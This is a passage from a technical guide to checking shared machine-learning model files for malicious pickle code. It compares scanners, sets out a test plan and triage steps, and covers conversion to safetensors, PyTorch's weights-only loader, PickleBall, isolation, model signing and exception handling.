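| Keras file that misuses Keras's own functions | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Malicious Lambda layer, HDF5 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
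| Two malicious skops files | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Malicious pickle with a `.skops` extension | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, both formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, both formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

PickleScan and the general antivirus program ClamAV flagged none of these files. Because of the malicious pickle's extension, PickleScan reported that it was "not a pickle". PickleScan flagged the same file when the researchers uploaded it with a `.pkl` or `.pt` extension.

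The two malicious skops files received the label "Safe", when "Not scanned" would have been accurate, because none of the scanners supported their format. The harmless Lambda layers did nothing, but Hugging Face labelled them "Unsafe" and JFrog reported that they contained malicious code. In the `.keras` files, Protect AI's scanner marked the harmless Lambda layer as suspicious and found no issue with the malicious one.

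Displaying the most severe result helped in three cases where only one scanner detected the attack, but it also passes on every false alarm and can't help if no scanner reads the format. The researchers tested only 11 files, too few to estimate error rates, and the companies may have improved their scanners since. The misleading "Safe" label is a more basic problem, because any hub that treats a file as safe when its scanners report nothing will make the same mistake with the next unsupported format.

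In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 practitioners (73.6%) said they would be more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub that scans its files. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security, which makes the answers more natural. But they recruited people through social media and direct contacts, so the percentage may not hold for practitioners in general.

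### Static scanning as an entry gate

An organisation can also scan models itself before admitting them to an internal registry. *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, examined whether static tools are reliable enough for this.

Nice prepared harmless and poisoned files using three common ways of saving pickle-based models. To make the poisoned files, Nice inserted code using several families of high-risk opcodes. Nice then compared Python's own disassembler, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan. Static scanning could detect the inserted code, but some tools flagged too many harmless models, and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass-or-fail rule based on a single tool is "brittle".

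Adding a second scanner helps only if it catches files the first one misses. If two scanners each miss 10% of malicious files, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But similar scanners tend to share weaknesses. In the DITTO comparison, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed to read the same seven malicious files, so a team that ran all three and ignored the errors would still have let in all seven.

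Combining scanners also combines their false alarms. A gate that rejected every file flagged by any of those three tools would reject nearly everything, because of Fickling's default settings. A static scanner is better paired with a tool that works differently, such as a dynamic scanner, than with another scanner that relies on a list of names.

Attackers can also adapt, since they can run public scanners on their own files before uploading them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found a set of attacks that got past even the best-performing scanner 89% of the time. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reported that one of its new attacks had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners tested. A scanner's false-negative rate on older attacks is a poor guide to how it would perform against someone who has studied it.

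### A test plan for the shop

The shop can test a scanner with four groups of files:

| Group | Files | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmless files | 100 models of the kinds the shop uses, including YOLO models and Keras models with Lambda layers | No alert |
| Harmless test samples | 30 files that run a small piece of code, which does no damage | An alert |
| Unsupported files | One file in each of several formats that the scanner's documentation does not list | A message that the scanner did not check the file |
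| Damaged files | 20 copies of files from the first two groups, cut short or corrupted | An alert or an error, but never a clean result |

The best harmless files for the test are models that the shop trained itself or models whose instructions somebody has read. Choosing files because a hub labels them "Safe" would repeat the bias in the DynaHug test. The harmless files should include difficult cases, because a scanner that clears 100 plain sets of weights may still wrongly flag every YOLO model.

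A team can test a scanner with harmless samples that each print a message or create an empty file with an agreed name. The samples should use different techniques, since 30 copies of one technique test only that technique. The team should keep them in a sandbox and off public hubs. It also needs to decide beforehand to count any such action as malicious, since DITTO treated demonstrations of this kind as safe when it used GPT-4.1-nano.

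**Unsupported and damaged files.** The shop should record each scan's exit code as well as the printed summary, so that it can count failed scans automatically. To generate more damaged files, it could use a fuzzer like the one Cisco built to test its own scanner. Cisco also saw the fuzzer as a way to help the developers of ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan.

The test itself has five steps:

1. Write down which verdicts count as an alarm, including "suspicious", and what will happen to unread files.
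2. Run the scanner with the same version, settings and command that the shop will use in its daily work.
3. Enter the results for the first two groups in a table of counts like ModelScan's, with a column for unread files, and list the other two groups separately.
4. Investigate every wrong result and adjust the settings if necessary.
5. Repeat the test with files that played no part in the adjustment.

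The fifth step matters because a team can easily fit an allowlist to its test files. If the shop permitted every import in its 100 harmless models, the scanner would raise no false alarms on them, but it might still flag the next harmless model.

The shop should be cautious about good results from small test sets. If the scanner catches all 30 malicious samples, it could still miss up to 10% of similar attacks, by the 3/*n* rule. If it passes all 100 harmless files, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%. The shop should repeat the test whenever it updates the scanner or its rules, switches to another language model, or adds a new format to its inventory.

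The unsupported and damaged files need a stricter standard than the other two groups. A few false alarms are tolerable if someone has time to review them. But if the scanner reports even one unreadable file as clean, the shop should fix the cause before letting the scanner approve files automatically.

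## Acting on the results

A team should decide how to respond to each possible scan result before it sees any, because a developer who is waiting for a model may read an unclear message too generously. Each scan of a model file ends in one of four ways:

| Outcome | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | The scanner read the whole file and found nothing | Admit the file, after a sandbox run if the format calls for one |
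| **Flagged** | The scanner found something that its rules treat as dangerous or suspicious | Block the file and investigate |
| **Unsupported** | The scanner can't read the format | Block the file and look for another scanner or another format of the same model |
| **Failed** | The scan stopped because of an error, a time limit or a missing library | Block the file, find the cause and scan again |

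Blocking means keeping the file in quarantine, where no application or developer's machine can load it.

Unsupported and failed files have to stay there because nobody has checked them. The publisher controls a file's format and whether it is damaged, so if unread files could pass, an attacker would only need to stop the scanner from reading a file. That is often easier than hiding harmful code from the scanner's rules.

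A file with no scan result may still contain pickle. Qin and colleagues followed up 1,266 recent files on Hugging Face that had a suspect extension but no valid scan result. Of these, 685 (54%) needed pickle to load, 580 did not, and one could not be accessed. None of the 685 was malicious, so a strict rule will mostly block harmless files. Staff will try to get round it unless the team has a quick way to resolve these cases.

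A team can start with the researchers' checks. They tried to load PyTorch files in an isolated container, opened NumPy files in a mode that refuses pickles, and looked inside NeMo archives for the file that the loader would read. A team that finds a pickle can extract it and scan it separately. If the file still can't be scanned, the team should reject it or use one of the protections described below.

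An automated build should continue only if the scanner returns the exit code that means "clean" and lists the model among the files it read.

### Triage of a flagged model

Triage means finding out quickly which alerts are serious. For a flagged model, the reviewer asks four questions:

1. Which operation caused the alert?
2. What arguments does the file pass to it, and what happens to the result?
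3. Does the library's source code explain why a model would need this operation?
4. Does a sandbox run agree with that explanation?

The reviewer can stop at the second question if the answer reveals something plainly harmful, such as a call that runs a system command. The team should then keep a copy of the file in quarantine, find any machine that has already loaded a file with the same hash, replace the credentials that machine could reach, and report the model to the hub. The reviewer can clear a file only if the answers to all four questions are satisfactory.

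The answer to the second question often explains an alarming name. Qin and colleagues describe a weather model, `aifs-single-2.0`, that all three older scanners flagged for `functools.partial`. This function fixes some of another function's arguments in advance, so it could prepare a harmful call. The weather model used it only to set up standard network layers.

Kellas and colleagues illustrate the third question with `ner-english-fast`, a model that finds names in English text and has been downloaded over a million times. Hugging Face's scanner warned about some of its imports. The researchers read the pickle's operations, then the source code of flair, the library that made the model, and confirmed that flair needed those imports. They point out that this is a lot of work for every user to repeat for every model, which is a good reason for a team to save its findings.

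A reviewer can save time by making a small model with the same library, saving it, and comparing the calls in that file with those in the downloaded one. Any call that appears only in the download needs an explanation. The library version matters because a library's classes can change. One speech model in the researchers' collection needed a class that its library had since stopped using, so a comparison with the current version would have made a harmless import look strange.

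### Clearing the detector's `getattr` call

Suppose PickleScan flags the shop's `detector.pt`, an Ultralytics YOLO model, for importing `builtins.getattr`.

**Operation.** The reviewer disassembles the pickle and finds one instruction that calls `getattr`.

The file passes `getattr` two arguments, the model's own detection layer and the text "forward", then stores the result in the same layer. The reviewer would have rejected the file if it had used `getattr` to reach into a Python module or one of Python's internal attributes.

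Pickle can't store a method's code, so when an object holds a reference to one of its own methods, Python saves a call to `getattr` that fetches the method at loading time. The reviewer finds where the Ultralytics source code stores the `forward` method and checks that the method only performs the layer's calculation.

In the sandbox, the model loads and processes several test photographs. The trace shows that it reads files in its own and Python's folders but does not start a program or contact another computer.

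The four answers agree, so the reviewer clears this call in this file. The record should include the file's hash, the arguments and the versions of PyTorch and Ultralytics. The shop should still keep `getattr` off its scanner's allowlist.

The reviewer may still have missed something, and an ordinary pickle loader would let the file call any function. The organization can reduce that risk by converting the model to a safer format, restricting which functions the loader can call, or isolating the model.

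### Converting a model to safetensors

The best option is a format that can't call functions. The team should first check whether the publisher already offers a safetensors version, then request that file by name, because many repositories also keep the old pickle. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned language models that came with an extra pickle containing the training settings. An application that only runs the model can normally leave that file out.

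Hugging Face has a tool that converts PyTorch models and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these proposals and found that most owners ignored them. A converted copy may therefore exist only in an unmerged proposal, and the team would have to request it by its commit hash.

The shop can also convert `detector.pt` itself:

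1. Load the file in a sandbox with no network access, run the test photographs and save the results.
2. Extract the state dictionary and save it as safetensors.
3. Copy the new file and the test results out, then delete the sandbox.
4. Check the new file's header and length, as for any other safetensors file.
5. Build the detector from Ultralytics' own code and load the new weights into it.
6. Run the same photographs and compare the results.

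The conversion needs a sandbox because it loads the pickle, which would run any malicious code inside. That code could also interfere with the new file, so the fourth step treats the file as untrusted. That step can't show whether an attacker has changed the weights.

The last step will catch many conversion mistakes. Casey and colleagues found that developers reported loading errors and worse performance after converting models. The safetensors file leaves out the detector's size and the names of the products the detector recognises, so the shop also has to supply both correctly.

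Safetensors may become more closely tied to PyTorch. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* reported that Hugging Face had offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

If conversion isn't practical, the shop can use PyTorch's weights-only loader by setting `weights_only=True`. This loader has its own pickle interpreter, which checks each function or class name against an allowlist and never imports modules named in the file. The allowlist covers what a state dictionary of ordinary tensors needs, plus some simple types such as `OrderedDict`. If the file contains any other name, loading stops with an error.

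PyTorch introduced the loader in version 1.13. The developers warned from version 2.4 that it would become the default, and PyTorch (2025) announced the change with version 2.6 on 29 January 2025. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* called the old default "inherently unsafe" and cited an attack by a ByteDance intern on large computing clusters. The new default does not protect a program that sets `weights_only=False` or supplies its own pickle module.

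Some harmless models don't work with the loader. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 repositories that offered only pickle models, and could analyse 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class outside the allowlist. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. They compared names in the files with the allowlist and did not load the models, so the figure excludes other causes of failure. It also covers only popular repositories in March 2025, and both the models and the allowlist have changed since.

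When the loader refuses a file, its error message suggests either setting `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can allow arbitrary code to run, or adding the missing names to the allowlist. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* recommends `weights_only=False` for old files that contain a complete model, such as `detector.pt`, but this makes sense only if the user trusts the file's source.

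A better first step is to call `torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint()`, which lists the names outside the allowlist without loading the file. The list can be incomplete, because a pickle may create some types, such as NumPy's data types, only during loading. After checking each name, a developer can permit it for one block of code with `safe_globals` or for the rest of the program with `add_safe_globals`. `safe_globals` is safer, because the exception doesn't apply to files loaded after that block.

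Neither option suits the detector. Allowing `getattr` would let the file call it with any arguments, so the shop would lose much of the protection it wanted.

Library developers can spare their users these decisions. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes how Megatron-core, a library for training large models, registers its own classes with PyTorch's restricted loader. Flair's developers instead turned the restriction off because their models needed other functions. A team can override this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which applies the restriction to every `torch.load` call. A flair model would then fail to load, and the team could decide what to do. The team should also check that nobody has set `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which restores the old default.

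Both of the PyTorch flaws in the shop's dependency scan were in this loader. The first let a file run commands. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) confirms that version 2.6.0 fixed it, and Ultralytics' *Community Notice* told users to install that version or later. The second flaw, which could corrupt memory, raised the safe minimum to 2.10.0. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader didn't check whether a file was adding dictionary entries to an object that wasn't a dictionary, or whether a tensor's declared size matched its data.

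PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.14 on 2 September. Even an up-to-date loader does not stop a file from using up the computer's resources, and the developers warn that memory corruption may still be possible.

### How PickleBall writes a policy for each library

PyTorch's default allowlist is the same for every library. PickleBall, the restricted loader from Kellas and colleagues, instead works out what a particular library's models need by reading its source code. It starts with the model's class and follows two rules:

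- If a class specifies a function to rebuild its objects, PickleBall permits the file to import and call that function. It then examines the types of the function's arguments.
- Otherwise, PickleBall permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes.

PickleBall repeats this for each new class until none are left. In the researchers' toy library, a `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`. It permits `Model` and moves on to `Tensor`, which names the function `read_weights_to_tensor`. That function's only argument is a file name, so the analysis ends. A pickle for this library may create a `Model` and call `read_weights_to_tensor`, but may not call a function that runs system commands.

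PickleBall enforces the policy by replacing Python's pickle module during loading. If a file imports something outside the policy, PickleBall supplies an inactive placeholder and raises an error only if the model uses it. This lets some harmless models work even when the policy omits something they import but don't use, such as a class that stores old training settings.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It blocked all 84 and loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%). The weights-only loader also blocked every malicious model, but loaded only 157 harmless ones (62.3%). The two differed on five libraries:

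| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by weights-only | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (Ultralytics) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. It loaded 182 of the 189 other harmless models (96%). The researchers explain that YOLO files refer to the same classes by inconsistent names, which the policy does not recognise. Qin and colleagues also point to these models' use of functions such as `getattr`. PickleBall is worth trying on the shop's `detector.pt`, but conversion is more likely to work.

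PickleBall added 2.62% to loading time on average. That figure is relative to the version of pickle written in Python, which is slower than the C version Python normally uses, so the real slowdown could be higher. Creating a policy took between 9 and 30 seconds per library.

The perfect score against malicious files doesn't show that PickleBall can stop attacks designed to defeat it, because none of the test files were. An attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way. The researchers know of no such attack but have not ruled one out. The policies also permit more than the models need. The policy for YOLOv11 permits 1,816 imports and 61 calls, while the test models used 63 imports and 11 calls.

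PickleBall also takes some upkeep. The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis would work, and a team needs a new policy whenever a library changes. The new policy may differ little from the old one. After one update to the library FlagEmbedding, the two were 90% similar and loaded the same test models.

### Keeping the model in isolation

If a model won't convert and no restricted loader accepts it, the team can run it permanently in isolation or do without it. The shop could put the detector in its own container or virtual machine, with no credentials and no outgoing connections. The web application would send the detector a photograph and get back the product's position as four numbers.

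The application should treat those numbers as untrusted input, checking that there are four and that they fall within the photograph. It should never accept a pickled object from the isolated model, because loading one would let an attacker run code in the application.

Isolation limits what malicious code can reach, but the detector still has access to every photograph it processes and can return false results. Isolation also needs maintenance for as long as the shop uses the model, whereas conversion is done once. A restricted loader and isolation work well together, since a flaw in one may not affect the other.

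### Where scans belong

The main scan should run when a model enters the organisation's internal registry, where its developers and applications get their models. This works only if they can't download models directly from a public hub. The scanner shouldn't have permission to approve files, in case an attacker compromises it. A separate process can read the scanner's verdict and move the file.

The build, which assembles the application for release, should compare each model's hash with the registry's approval record and stop if the hash is missing or the approval has expired. Rescanning an unchanged model file at every build would add little, but the build should scan the lockfile and the shop's own code, which change more often.

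An approval can also become outdated while the file stays the same:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New scanner version or rules | The static scan of every approved model |
| New advisory data | The version check of every lockfile, container image and loader |
| New version of the loader or the model's library | The static check for that loader, the sandbox run and any PickleBall policy |
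| New commit of the model | The whole process |

Repeating static scans takes little time. Qin and colleagues measured 0.25 seconds per file for Fickling on a laptop, so scanning 10,000 models would take about 42 minutes. DITTO, which uses a language model, would take almost 12 hours for the same number.

Advisory data needs regular checks because early or incomplete entries can hide a flaw. GitHub's entry for the second weights-only flaw lists the affected package as `pytorch`, but developers install it from PyPI as `torch`. A scanner using only that entry could miss the shop's copy. OSV also has an entry under the correct name.

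### Hashes and signatures

A verdict applies only to the exact files that the scanner read. The approval record should therefore include the hash of every file in the model's folder, even `config.json`, along with the scanner and loader versions, the verdict and the reviewer's explanation.

Someone who can replace a model may also be able to replace the list of hashes. A digital signature guards against this. The signer uses a private key to sign the list, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed.

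The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing models in which a single signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model, and it works with any model format. The signer can use an ordinary key, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that avoids long-lived keys.

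With Sigstore, the signer logs in and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a log records each signature, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model without permission. When checking a signature, the user has to specify the signer's expected identity, because a valid signature from an unknown account provides little information about the model.

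A valid signature doesn't make a file safe if an attacker controls the signer's accounts or systems, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a package registry signs a release uploaded with a stolen token just as it signs a genuine one. The signing service can have flaws too. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes one in Sigstore that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

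The publisher's signature, if there is one, shows where the model came from. The shop's registry should add its own signature after approving the model, and the build can require that signature. If the shop converts the model to safetensors, the publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file, so the registry has to sign it and record the hash of the original.

Adoption of the OpenSSF standard is growing but incomplete. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with the model hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload.

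OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) adds IBM and Cohere to the adopters, but lists support in more hubs and frameworks as future work. The developers were still discussing how model signatures should relate to other signed records. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still the latest version in May 2026, is labelled "alpha", an early stage of development. The shop can already use the software in its own registry, but it can't expect every downloaded model to be signed. For now, it should keep its scan verdicts in a separate record that refers to the file hashes, which also lets it withdraw an approval without changing the model.

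### Alert fatigue

People who see too many false alarms start to ignore alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each of the 3,019 recent pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "caution" or "unsafe" would need about 755 hours. Checking only the "unsafe" files would have found nothing but false alarms.

Grouping alerts by cause reduces the work. The 219 repositories that didn't fit PyTorch's allowlist used only 36 different functions and classes outside it, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. A team could examine each of the 36 once, permit those that are harmless with any arguments, and leave functions such as `getattr` for individual review. The team should also record how many alerts it closes and why, since a rule that has produced only false alarms probably needs to be more specific.

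Alert fatigue affects software developers as well as reviewers. Kellas and colleagues say that users pressure library maintainers into turning off the weights-only loader so that old models keep working. Turning it off removes the protection for everyone who uses the library.

### Exceptions

Sometimes a team needs a model before it has resolved an alert. The shop might want its detector running before the holiday season, while the converted model still gives slightly different results. It can make an exception if the exception is narrow and ends on a fixed date.

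The record should identify the file by its hash and state the unresolved finding, the reason for the exception, the temporary protection, the expiry date and who is responsible for the permanent fix. For example, the shop might allow the detector to run for 14 days in an isolated container, after which the build would automatically reject the file. The exception should end early if the file, its loader or the scanner's finding changes.

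The developer who wants the model should not approve the exception. The manager responsible for the returns tool can decide whether the need justifies the risk, and a security reviewer can confirm that the temporary protection works. Neither person should be able to switch off the build's check without the other, as the attacker did alone with LiteLLM's approval rules.

Files that the scanner doesn't support or fails to scan need a stricter rule than files with known findings, such as an unexplained call, because a manager can't judge the risk of a file that nobody has been able to read. An exception should allow such a file to run only in isolation, and renewing the exception should require evidence that the team has made progress in reading or replacing the file.
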